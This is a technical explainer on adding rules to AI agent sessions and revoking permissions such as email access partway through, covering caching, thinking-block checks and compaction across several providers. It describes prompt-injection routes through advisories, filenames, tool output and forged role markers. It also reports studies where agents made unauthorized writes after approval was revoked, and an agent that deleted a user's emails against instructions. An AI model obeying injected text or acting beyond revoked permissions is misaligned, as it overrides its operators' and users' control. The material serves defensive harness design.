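Adding a rule at the end of a session costs only a few cents, but the rule also needs the operator's authority. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the only model that accepted an operator's message partway through a conversation. On every other Claude model, the operator had to either edit the system prompt, which forced a full prefill, or add a user message, which had less authority. Anthropic has since extended the feature to its newer models, and OpenAI and Google have their own ways to do this.

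### System messages in the middle of a conversation

The harness adds a rule for Claude by appending a message with the role "system" to the history. In the axios case, the message could read, "axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 contain malware. Do not install either version, and roll back if one is present." The earlier history stays cached, and on later requests the server can read the rule from the cache too.

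According to Anthropic, a system message added mid-session takes priority over user messages, the top-level system prompt and earlier system messages. If the system prompt allows the agent to install packages and a message at request 60 forbids it, the ban applies from then on, unless the operator lifts it with a later message.

The old text stays in the prompt because deleting or rewriting a system message already sent would break the cache match from that point. On the newest Claude models, such an edit would also invalidate any later thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning that the harness sends back with each request. An operator who revises a rule five times therefore leaves every version in the history, and the model must infer that only the latest one applies.

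The wording of a rule or warning also affects how well it works. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come from the operator, and recommends stating what has changed instead of ordering the model to override someone. "These two versions contain malware" is therefore likely to work better than "Ignore the user's request to install axios".

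Operators can use the same channel to loosen rules. Anthropic describes a mode in which a system message gives the model standing permission to launch groups of helper agents. The harness repeats a short version of the message every few turns and sends a notice when the mode ends. If a bug stops the harness from sending that notice, the model receives no signal that the permission has expired.

A rule in the history can get lost when the harness compacts the session by replacing the history with a shorter summary. In Codex, as Bolin describes, the compacted history contains an encrypted item, so the operator cannot read that item to check that the rule survived. A sensible precaution is to move the rule into the standing instructions at that point, when the edit adds little computation.

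### From the warning to the model's next token

Suppose an agent starts a three-minute test suite, and the operator hears about the malicious axios versions 40 seconds later. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The response to request 60 ends with a call to run the tests, and the harness starts them. |
| 0:40 | The operator issues the warning. The harness holds it. |
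| 3:00 | The tests finish. The harness builds request 61 from the old history, the test results and the warning, in that order. |
| Moments later | The server loads the history from its cache and prefills the results and the warning. The model's first new token can take the warning into account. |

The warning waits 2 minutes and 20 seconds, nearly all of it because the model isn't running during the tests. The harness can't put the warning between the tool call and its result, because Anthropic's API rejects such a request, probably because the model is designed to receive each result directly after its call. This restriction doesn't add to the delay, since a warning placed there would also have to wait for request 61.

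A system message containing text generally has to follow a user message, and it must either end the message list or come just before a model response. Tool results count as a user message, so the harness can add a warning after every round of tool calls. If the model calls several tools at once, the harness can't add the warning until the slowest call finishes.

The rules differ slightly for tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search. If the server pauses a long response after a tool result, the harness can add a text warning before the response resumes.

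The harness can shorten the wait by stopping the tests. It would send back a result reporting the interruption, followed immediately by the warning. Stopping them is worth the lost work if the running command might install the bad package.

A warning that arrives while the model is generating a response is more likely to come too late, because the response could still end with a command to install axios. A simple harness would run the command and deliver the warning with the result, by which time the malware might be active. A harness could instead check for waiting warnings before running each tool call. If it found one, it would return a result stating that the command had not been run, followed by the warning, so the model could consider the new rule when choosing its next step.

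Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are exceptions because they may ignore a system message placed just after a tool result. Anthropic trains them to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and they may treat the message as untrusted text. During a series of tool calls, however, a warning has to go in that position. Anthropic's workaround is to put the user's own words in the same message as the tool results, but it still recommends a separate system message for notices from the harness. Operators using these two models should test whether late warnings work and should not rely on them alone to stop a dangerous action.

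### Reminders that last for one step

Some messages to the model are useful only briefly, such as a notice that a command has just crashed or a reminder that the user hasn't had an update in a while. If a harness adds such messages after every round of tool calls, the history fills with outdated copies.

In the low-overhead alternative from the previous section, the harness drops each warning from the following request. This causes a problem on Claude Fable 5.1 and other recent Claude models, because the server checks that the conversation before each thinking block is unchanged. If the harness deletes an old warning, the thinking blocks after it fail the check.

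Anthropic addresses this with a field called clear_at, which is in beta. When the harness sets it to "next_user_message", the reminder becomes turn-scoped, so its text appears in the prompt only until the next user message. After that, the harness still sends the reminder in its list, but the server leaves it out of the prompt and doesn't charge for it. Because the list hasn't changed, the thinking blocks remain valid.

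The cache also keeps working, as long as the last breakpoint comes before the reminder. On the next request, the server reads everything up to that breakpoint from the cache. It then processes the model's last response and the new tool results, as it would without the reminder. A 50-token reminder therefore adds only about 50 tokens to process.

The harness has to resend old reminders exactly as it first sent them. If it rebuilds its messages from current data, it could easily alter an old reminder, for instance by inserting the latest token count into one from ten steps earlier.

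Turn-scoped messages are a poor choice for lasting rules. Tool results count as user messages here, so a turn-scoped ban on axios would disappear after the next round of tool calls. The server would return no error, and the ban would still be in the harness's copy of the conversation, so someone checking the log could easily assume the model was still receiving it. A lasting ban belongs in an ordinary system message. Turn-scoped messages suit information that soon expires, such as a live risk score that the harness updates after each step.

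### Codex's permission messages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI, so operators put their instructions in developer messages. If two messages with the same level of authority conflict, the later one applies.

At the start of a session, Codex describes the agent's permissions in a message with the developer role. If the user changes the sandbox or approval settings partway through, Codex appends a complete new description in the same format, as Bolin explains. Both descriptions remain in the history, but the later one supersedes the earlier one.

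Using the same format probably makes the change easier for the model to follow, because the new description puts the current limits in one place. If Codex added only "You may no longer write to this folder", the model would have to combine that sentence with the older permissions.

Codex handles a change of working directory in the same way, except that the new message has the user role, as the original message about the directory did. This seems reasonable because the message describes the agent's surroundings and does not restrict what it may do.

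OpenAI's automatic caching doesn't place a breakpoint after a developer message added late in a session, so the server processes the message both when it first arrives and on the next request. Later requests can read it from the cache. The repeated processing hardly matters for a 300-token rule. For a long policy document, the harness can avoid this by marking the end of the message as an explicit breakpoint.

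Changing other settings can unexpectedly alter the start of the prompt. For example, changing a request's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, can alter the hidden instructions OpenAI puts there. On GPT-6 models, the harness can avoid this by appending an item that changes the effort from that point on. Anthropic has a similar option in beta.

Developers can also have OpenAI store the conversation and add up to 20 items to it at a time, including developer messages. They can instead change the "instructions" field sent with each call, but a reply in *Conversation api with changing system prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, warns that this can lose the cache discount.

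### Gemini and open-weight models

Google's *Interactions API* describes an interface to Gemini in which the server can store the conversation, but the system instruction applies to only one interaction. The harness has to resend it with each one, so an operator can change a rule by sending a different instruction with the next interaction.

This design makes it easy to lose a rule by accident. If a harness sends the system instruction only with the first interaction, the model will not receive it on the second, even though it still receives the rest of the conversation. Changing the instruction may also cause a cache miss if Google's server places it at the start of the prompt, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers do.

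Google also has a Live API for continuous voice and video sessions. According to its developer guide, *Administra sesiones para la API de Live*, an app can send new text with the system role during a session, and the updated instructions stay in effect until the session ends. The guide lists web apps as unsupported.

An undated reply in Wazbat's forum thread *Unable to update gemini live session configuration without closing the existing session* contradicts this, saying that developers can change the settings only when they resume a session. The two accounts may differ because of the date, the model or the software library. Developers should test the model and library they use, because an app could send the new rule successfully without the model applying it.

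With open-weight models on vLLM or SGLang, whether a harness can add a system message partway through a session depends largely on the model's chat template, a short script distributed with the model that turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. Some templates keep a system message wherever the harness puts it, while others return an error if one appears after the start.

An operator who runs the model can edit its template, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a late system message. If the model was trained with system messages only at the start, later ones may have little effect.

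The operator should compare the full prompt with and without the new message before relying on this method. If the template moves the message to the front, the server must recompute the history even though the harness added it at the end.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Authority | Earliest moment it takes effect | Effect on the cache | Supported models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited top-level system prompt or developer instructions | Operator | Next request | Misses from the change onward | Claude and OpenAI models |
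| Claude mid-conversation system message | Operator; overrides earlier system messages | Next request, after any pending tool results | Earlier history stays cached | Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5 |
| Claude turn-scoped system message | Operator, until the next user message or tool result | Same as above | Earlier history stays cached; the reminder does not | Same as above, in beta |
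| OpenAI late developer message | Operator; below OpenAI's system messages | Next request | Earlier history stays cached | OpenAI models |
| Ordinary user message | End user | Next request | Earlier history stays cached | All of these models |
| Gemini system instruction | Operator, for one interaction | Next interaction | Probably misses if the instruction changes | Gemini models in the Interactions API |
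| Gemini Live system-role message | Operator | During the session, or after resuming it; accounts conflict | Unclear | Some Live API setups |
| Late system message on vLLM or SGLang | Depends on the model's training | Next request | Earlier history stays cached if the template keeps the order | Depends on the template |

### Warnings that providers add themselves

AI companies also add their own warnings. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt or, in narrow cases, stop Claude from responding. If the instructions go into the top-level system prompt, the server has to reprocess the conversation. The extra computation seems reasonable, since only flagged conversations require it.

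Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists six reminders that Claude may receive "when a classifier fires" or another condition is met. Their names suggest they cover images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and a general category called "system warning". Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. Adding it there leaves the cache for earlier messages intact.

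These published prompts cover Claude's website and apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to them do not apply to the API, and that the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A coding agent that an operator runs through the API therefore may not receive the same reminders.

OpenAI can also insert system messages to steer its models, and it acknowledges that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. Since system messages outrank developer messages, a hidden one could make an agent ignore an operator's instruction for reasons that don't appear in the harness's log.

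### Fake reminders and untrusted text

If genuine reminders appear inside user messages between certain tags, a user can easily imitate them by typing the same tags and claiming to be Anthropic. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn. It also tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions.

This gives Claude a good reason to reject a fake reminder that would switch off a safety rule. A fake reminder that adds restrictions is harder to recognise and could make an agent refuse legitimate work.

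A harness that puts its own warnings in user messages has the same problem. Roles provide better protection because the application sets them separately from the text. If a user types "system:" at the start of a message, the message is still a user message.

But this protection works only if the harness controls what goes into its system messages. Anthropic warns developers never to put raw tool output, retrieved documents or web pages in these messages, because Claude would treat any instructions in that material as coming from the operator. The harness should leave it in tool results, which also have no authority by default under OpenAI's Model Spec.

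A harness could easily break this rule by automatically copying new security advisories into running sessions as system messages. Anyone who can insert a sentence into an advisory could then use the operator's authority to instruct every agent that receives it. It would be safer for the harness to extract only the package name and version numbers, check their format and insert them into a sentence the operator has already written.

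Even a routine notice can contain untrusted text. Anthropic suggests using system messages to tell Claude when files have changed on disk. But if the project came from a stranger, a filename could contain an instruction. The harness could avoid this by reporting only that files have changed and letting the agent look up the names with a tool.

Anthropic allows the harness to relay what the end user types while the agent is working. On most supported models, the harness can put this in a system message that clearly identifies the words as the user's. The model can then take the new request into account without abandoning its current task. The label is important because system messages normally carry the operator's authority.

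Operators who run their own models also need to protect the markers that separate roles in the final prompt. If a web page contains the characters for the marker that opens a system message, and the server converts them into the real marker, the page can create its own system message. The server should treat those characters as ordinary text whenever they come from a user, a tool or a document.

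## Can a permission be revoked partway through?

An appended message can instruct an agent to stop sending email, but the model might not comply. A permission can be enforced more firmly than most rules, because an email goes out only if the harness runs the call and a mail service accepts it, and either one can block the email.

An operator who wants to withdraw email access during a session might delete the tool's definition from the prompt, tell the model that the tool is no longer available, or refuse to carry out the model's calls to it. People might call any of these actions "revoking access", but their effects are very different.

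| Operator's action | Effect on the cache | Effect on the model | Can the email still go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tool's definition | Nearly the whole prompt needs recomputing | Loses the definition but keeps earlier calls in its history | Yes, if the harness would still run the call |
| Announce the withdrawal at the end | History stays cached | Knows that it should stop | Yes, if the model tries anyway and the harness runs the call |
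| Refuse the call outside the model | None | May keep trying | Not by the blocked route |

Deleting the email tool's definition invalidates about as much of the cache as editing the system prompt, because tool definitions come even earlier. Deletion alone also might not stop the emails, since the model could imitate earlier email calls in its history and the harness might still contain the code that runs them. The harness can protect better, and keep the cache, by refusing the calls and telling the model that the permission has been withdrawn.

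### How Anthropic and OpenAI withdraw a tool

In Anthropic's API, the harness lists every tool at the start. It can later withdraw one tool, or every tool from an outside tool server, by appending a system message with a tool_removal block that names what to withdraw. A tool_addition block can restore it. The original list never changes, so the cache still matches.

The API rejects tool removals in turn-scoped messages, so a removal can't expire by accident after the next tool result. It also rejects removals just after the server has paused a response, so the harness has to let the response resume before removing the tool.

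Anthropic describes these blocks as changing which tools are "offered" to the model. The harness should still reject any call to a withdrawn tool.

OpenAI recommends leaving the tool definitions in place and restricting which tools the model can call. Setting tool_choice to "none" turns off tool use for a request, while allowed_tools limits the model to a chosen list. The harness has to send these settings with every later request. If a bug drops allowed_tools at request 75, the email tool becomes callable again. Because the settings include no explanation for the model, it makes sense to also append a developer message explaining the change.

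Both companies also let the harness defer a tool, which keeps its definition out of the prompt until the agent needs it. Deferring suits tools that an operator might want to withhold, such as one that makes payments, because the harness can leave them unloaded. But if the model can search for deferred tools and load them itself, the operator also needs to remove the withheld tool from the search or block its calls.

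### When a tool server changes its list

Many agents get tools from separate programs, called servers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A server can notify the harness mid-session that its list of tools has changed. The harness can then fetch the new list and replace the old one in the prompt.

Bolin explains that changing the available tools during a long Codex conversation can cause a cache miss that takes a lot of extra computation. Even changing their order is enough to cause a miss. An early version of Codex had cache misses because it listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order.

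If the server has removed a tool, the harness can safely keep the old definition for a while, because the server should reject any call to that tool. Ignoring a changed definition is riskier. For example, the server might add an instruction to a tool's description to get the customer's consent before each use. An agent with the old description wouldn't have this instruction, and the server might have no way to check for consent.

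The harness can avoid this choice by appending the new definition. Anthropic's API accepts a full tool definition in a later system message, which replaces any earlier definition with the same name. OpenAI has a similar item for adding tools during a conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation and loads tools from newly connected servers on demand, so servers can connect or disconnect without invalidating the cache.

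### Deny rules for a tool and for a command

Claude Code users can write a deny rule for an entire tool or for some uses of it. The rule "Bash" blocks the shell tool completely, while "Bash(rm *)" blocks only shell commands that match the pattern for deleting files.

In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a whole tool leaves the tool definitions in the prompt unchanged if tool search is active, which is the default on supported models. Without tool search, Claude Code deletes the blocked tool's definition, which invalidates the cache, and lifting the rule invalidates it again.

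A pattern rule never changes the tool definitions. Claude Code checks it at each attempted call, so the rule could stop a command in a response the model is already generating, before a whole-tool rule would apply. However, it covers far fewer calls than a whole-tool rule.

Agentao, an agent harness, runs a similar check on every call (*Agentao*, 2026). It checks the tool, its arguments, the session's state and the current policy, then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. It combines several layers of rules so that a broad permission can't override a restriction set for one task.

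### Email access withdrawn at request 60

Suppose a customer has asked an agent to email a set of documents to ten suppliers. The agent has sent three messages, and its response to request 60 ends with a call to send the fourth. The harness has just passed that call to the mail service when the customer withdraws consent.

It may be too late to stop the fourth message. The harness can ask the mail service to cancel it, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation in MCP is cooperative. An acknowledgement means only that the server accepted or attempted the cancellation, so the message might still go out.

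If the harness can't tell what happened, it should report the result as unknown, because a report of failure could lead the agent to send the message again.

The operator can also revoke the credential that lets the agent use the mail account. Anthropic's API keeps credentials for MCP servers outside the prompt, so revoking one should leave the cache intact. Revoking it should stop the agent from sending new messages with that credential, but other credentials derived from it might still work, and the mail service might already have accepted messages for later delivery.

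Zhu and Wang tested this problem without real outside services. An action scheduled before the revocation still went ahead in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that only stopped the system from issuing new permissions. The action failed in both runs that also blocked it at the point where it would take effect. The tests show how an action can go ahead after revocation, but not how often this happens in real mail systems.

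A scheduled message might also be covered by a second permission that is still valid. *ResidualAuth* (2026) considers an export that an agent schedules before its manager loses the relevant permission. The export should stop if it depended entirely on that permission, but it can go ahead if someone else had independently authorized it. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs a record of who granted each permission.

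The fifth message should be easy to stop because the harness hasn't started sending it. But a person might have approved the remaining messages earlier, and some harnesses don't check whether an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands SDK, two widely used agent toolkits, ran approved calls without rereading the approval policy or the outside state. In LangChain runs where the relevant facts changed before execution, all 28 attempted writes went through without valid authority. In matching runs, a check at execution blocked all 28.

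Even a check made just before an action can miss a revocation that comes a moment later. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an agent's software checked an approval service and then wrote to a separate ticket service. When the approval was revoked between those steps, the write went through in all 15 runs. No writes went through when the approval service instead issued a short-lived permit for that exact write, which the ticket service used up as it made the change.

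Such a permit can remain valid after a revocation, but only until it expires. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, far less than a model usually takes to respond.

### The old plan and the failed retries

After the fourth message, the model's history still contains a plan to email six more suppliers and several examples of successful emails. Santos-Grueiro tested models in this kind of situation, using 18 tasks in which agents prepared a change to a record and then wrote it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held.

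Partway through the task, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions was changed. Agents received either a factual notice, a tool for checking the current status, or no signal. The table shows how often an agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when nothing outside the model blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
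| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused the others as possible cybersecurity requests.

Without a signal, the agents often went ahead, partly because they had no way to discover some of the changes. But they could have found 14 of the changes with their ordinary tools, and GPT still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9.

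A notice worked much better than a status tool for every model except GPT, the only one that usually checked the tool. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because it had requested the write together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. So an operator who withdraws email access should tell the agent promptly rather than rely on it to check.

If the model tries to send the fifth message, the harness blocks it and returns an error. In the LangChain tests, Qwen tended to repeat a blocked write, while the other models usually read the current state first. In a separate set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to a production system. After being blocked, they published to a separately approved staging system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so these agents were following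 the rules.

The wording of the refusal probably matters. A bare authentication error looks like an expired login, so a resourceful agent could reasonably search for another credential. A safer message would be, "The customer has withdrawn permission to email these documents. Save the remaining messages as drafts." The harness could also stop the session if the agent retries a few times.

### Old approvals that still work

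An approval can become invalid even if nobody revokes it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, studied a coding agent whose file edits wait for approval. One session queued an edit to a file, and a second session then changed the file. When the first edit was approved, the software checked who was making the change and which file it affected, but not whether the file was still the same version, so the edit overwrote the second session's work.

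This happened in the only live run that met the test's conditions, which proves the failure is possible but is too little data to usefully estimate how often it happens. In 300 controlled cases, adding a version check blocked all 160 conflicting edits and allowed all 140 valid ones.

The same paper reports a more unusual case in which a caching fault changed the target of a tool call. Two customers, Alpha and Beta, shared a cached prompt prefix on vLLM. The researchers interrupted the loading of that prefix, but the server still treated the missing part as available. In all 10 runs, Beta's agent then generated a correctly formatted tool call that named Alpha as the customer.

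The researchers used small models, deliberately caused the fault, and recorded the calls without executing them. Still, a mail service should identify the customer from the login and never from a name the model supplies.

Permissions can also persist in an agent's long-term memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems that store facts for agents to look up later. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let the agent send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

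Two systems returned the revoked policy along with the new one, although one, mem0, did so only after the researchers turned off its default filter. Both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Agents using these systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

Adding an instruction to disregard outdated facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%. A filter that removed revoked policies before the agent could read them reduced the rate to zero.

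The agents received the text of both policies with nothing to show which was current, so they weren't knowingly ignoring a revocation. This makes the poor result for the added instruction unsurprising. A mid-session message is clearer because it comes after the old rule and can name it. But if an agent saves its email permission to memory, the operator has to revoke it there too, or the permission could return in a later session.

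This problem seems to get less attention than storing and finding memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieval and 72 with authority, meaning what permits stored information to influence an action. Only 27 included a way to undo decisions based on stored information.

Ding and colleagues describe the counts as estimates, and they used judgment to classify each work. They also deliberately searched for work on authority and rollback, so their sample probably overstates how common such work is.

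### Tool calls that run before the model asks

Some research systems save time by guessing which tool the agent will need and running it early. For example, a harness might fetch a customer's inbox while the model is still deciding what to do. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) defines these speculative tool calls as ones issued before the agent has chosen the course of action that requires them. If the guess is wrong, the harness discards the result.

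Discarding the result of a tool call doesn't undo its effects, such as a sent email. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 calls, 45% of which had irreversible effects, and compared ways of deciding which calls to run early. Running only the guesses that seemed likely to be right reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. A rule against running any tool with declared side effects early eliminated it by design. The rule still let about 214 harmless calls run early in each stream, and it delayed about 41 correct guesses until the system had confirmed them.

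A sandbox allows more speculation because it can reverse changes to files and processes. *AOSpec* (2026) uses this method but excludes effects that a sandbox can't contain.

Revoking a permission can create a timing problem even for reads that look harmless. The harness might fetch the inbox at 10:00:00, lose permission at 10:00:01 and give the contents to the model at 10:00:02. It should therefore check the permission before fetching the data and again before using it. The second check can't help if the fetch itself has already revealed private information, for instance in a search query sent to another company.

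Codex and Claude Code run their ordinary tools after the model requests them, so this gap mainly concerns experimental systems and harnesses that operators build themselves.

### Why the prompt still matters

If a tool only sends email, and the operator has blocked it in both the harness and the mail service, there is little need to tell the model. A notice mainly saves the agent from wasting time on failed attempts.

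A shell is harder to restrict because the same tool can run tests, edit files and send email. Blocking it entirely would stop most coding work, while blocking only the usual mail commands would leave many other ways to send email.

Approving individual commands doesn't fully solve this either. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval failed to cover what the agent did. In one case, a script's contents changed after the user approved running it but before it ran. In others, the approved text hid some of the command's arguments or caused a different program to run. These cases show that the text of a command can reveal little about its effects. Thirteen of the advisories concerned OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

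The operator can keep mail credentials out of the sandbox and cut off the shell's network access. The agent would then have to send email through a separate tool, which the harness can check. But it also could not download software packages unless the operator allowed certain sites.

Some restrictions depend on meaning and are difficult to enforce with any technical check. Suppose the customer withdraws consent only for the confidential documents, so the agent may still email suppliers about delivery dates. The allowed and forbidden messages use the same tool, credential and recipients. The harness could block the original files as attachments, but it might not detect a paraphrase of one in an ordinary message. To keep the agent from sending such a paraphrase, the operator has to rely at least partly on the model following the new instruction.

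## Which changes are delayed or refused until the session restarts?

An instruction that relies on the model following it can't work until it reaches the model. Some products delay a change to avoid a cache miss, so an operator can save a new rule to disk while the agent continues under the old one.

### Edits that Claude Code holds back

Claude Code users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads the file in the project's main folder when a session starts and keeps that copy in memory. If a developer adds the axios ban to the file at request 60, request 61 still contains the old text. The edit takes effect once the user restarts Claude Code, clears the conversation or compacts it. A user's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to all their projects, works the same way.

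An instruction file in a subfolder loads only when the agent first opens a file in that subfolder. Edits made before then take effect, but later edits leave the old text in the history.

Companies can also install a central CLAUDE.md on every developer's machine. Claude reads these files at the start of a session, so an urgent warning added there probably reaches only new sessions. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as guidance and recommends enforced settings for anything the company needs to block. Those settings can also take effect sooner, since a rule that denies a whole tool applies without a restart.

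Claude Code downloads upgrades in the background but applies them only at the next launch. An upgrade typically changes the system prompt or the tool definitions, which would cause a full cache miss in a running session. If Anthropic released a version with a safer system prompt, sessions already open would keep using the old prompt until they restarted.

Restarting a session doesn't always apply a new system prompt. When a user resumes an old conversation, Claude Code by default keeps the conversation's original system prompt, even if the operator supplied a new one at launch. The new prompt applies only after the next compaction or in a new conversation. An operator who restarts every agent and resumes its work could easily but mistakenly believe that the new prompt is in force. In some configurations, Claude Code rebuilds the prompt on every request, so operators should check which behaviour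 applies to theirs.

Plugins add tools and instructions to Claude Code. If reloading them would force the server to reprocess the whole conversation, Claude Code shows a warning and doesn't reload them until the user repeats the command with "--force". In sessions without an interactive terminal, such as automated runs, changes to a plugin's MCP servers don't take effect until the next session, even after a reload. Disabling a plugin with a compromised server might therefore leave the server's tools available to an automated agent that is already running. In an emergency, a deny rule covering those tools would be better.

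### Fixed settings in Managed Agents

Anthropic runs both the harness and the model in Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Session operations* states that the system prompt, the model and the agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) can't change once a session exists. The operator can still append a new rule on models that accept system messages partway through a session.

The operator can replace the lists of tools and MCP servers, including their permission policies, but only while the session is idle. If the agent is working, the operator has to interrupt it and wait for it to stop.

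If the agent has an open workflow run, a job that can continue while the session is idle, the server rejects the change. Interrupting the session doesn't end the run, so the operator has to wait for it to finish or send a message asking the agent to stop it. Messaging the agent is a poor way to revoke a tool because it relies on the agent's cooperation. Revoking the tool's credential avoids this problem.

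| Change | When it takes effect | Can an appended message deliver it sooner? | Does Anthropic give caching as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main or personal CLAUDE.md | After a restart, clear or compaction | Yes, the user can type the new rule | Indirectly |
| Claude Code upgrade | Next launch | New instructions only, not new software | Partly; waiting avoids a surprise cache miss |
| New system prompt for a resumed conversation | After compaction, or in a new conversation | Yes | Yes |
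| Plugin reload that would reprocess everything | When the user adds "--force" | Instructions only | Yes |
| Plugin's MCP servers in an automated session | Next session | It can tell the agent to avoid a tool, but not block it | Yes |
| System prompt in Managed Agents | Never in that session | Yes, on supported models | No |
| Tools in Managed Agents | Once the session is idle | It can tell the agent to avoid a tool, but not block it | No |

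The entry for CLAUDE.md is "indirectly" because Anthropic's caching guide is presented as explaining why some settings wait for a restart, but its passage on CLAUDE.md mentions only that Claude Code holds the file in memory. Caching is a plausible reason for the fixed system prompt in Managed Agents, but Anthropic may also want each session to keep a single configuration.

At least some of these delays are design choices that Anthropic could reverse. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a new output style (instructions about how Claude should write) took effect only after the user cleared the conversation or started a new one. Claude Code now appends the new style as a message, so it applies from the user's next message and the history stays cached. CLAUDE.md edits could presumably work the same way.

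### Preserved thinking

On some Claude models, editing an early instruction can also make the next request fail. The cause is preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 and describes in a help article and a developer guide.

Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that each thinking block (the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning) is tied to the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before it. If any of these has changed, the block fails the "prefix check". The API then returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the failing blocks, and Claude answers without them.

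The help article, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists the models and accounts covered:

| Model | Accounts created before August 31, 2026 | Accounts created on or after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Not covered | Covered |

The check applies to accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. People who use Claude Code or Claude's website don't need to do anything, because those products handle the blocks themselves.

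Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, training a new model on another model's outputs. Without it, someone could alter the earlier messages in a way that made Claude reveal what an encrypted block contained. Distillers could collect that reasoning through thousands of fake accounts and use it to train a model that lacks Claude's safeguards. Anthropic mentions better caching only as an additional benefit.

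The check still discourages the same edits that caching does. On a covered account, editing the system prompt invalidates the cache and every thinking block in the session, because the system prompt comes before all of them. If the harness isn't set up to drop those blocks, the request fails and the agent stops.

Some operators reach Claude through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter also passes on this error, and it drops the blocks only if the developer asks it to. An operator who rewrote the system prompt of 10,000 sessions without testing this could halt all of them at once. This would enforce a ban on installing axios, but it would also prevent the agents from removing a copy they had already installed.

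In an emergency, dropping the blocks is usually better than halting. The agent keeps its messages and tool results but may have to work out its plan again, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output. Appending a system message or a tool change avoids the problem because neither alters anything before the existing blocks.

Appending to the history can't remove text that should never have been there, such as a password or a malicious instruction from a web page. Anthropic tells developers who delete such text to delete every later thinking block too. This makes sense for safety as well as for the check, since those blocks may repeat the password or build on the malicious instruction.

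### Compaction as a chance to refresh the rules

Compaction already requires the server to process a new prompt, so updating the standing instructions at the same time adds little cost. If the tools and system prompt take up 15,000 tokens, editing them during compaction on Opus 5.5 adds at most 7 cents, compared with 96 cents in the middle of a 200,000-token session.

When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk. The first time it compacts a resumed conversation, it also switches that conversation to the current system prompt. A developer who has just edited CLAUDE.md can therefore run "/compact" to apply the edit without losing the whole session.

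If the harness replaces the entire history with a plain-text summary, no old thinking blocks remain to fail the check. If it writes its own summary of the older messages but keeps the latest ones word for word, the thinking blocks in the latest messages fail because they now follow a different history. Anthropic's compaction feature, which is in beta, can keep recent messages without causing this failure.

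According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds instruction files from subfolders and rules that apply only to certain file types to the message history, so compaction summarizes them with the rest of the conversation. They can load again when the agent next opens a matching file, but until then the agent has only the parts of them that the summary kept. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must remain in full after compaction into the main CLAUDE.md.

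### When the summary leaves out the rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In Yue's real inbox, the agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

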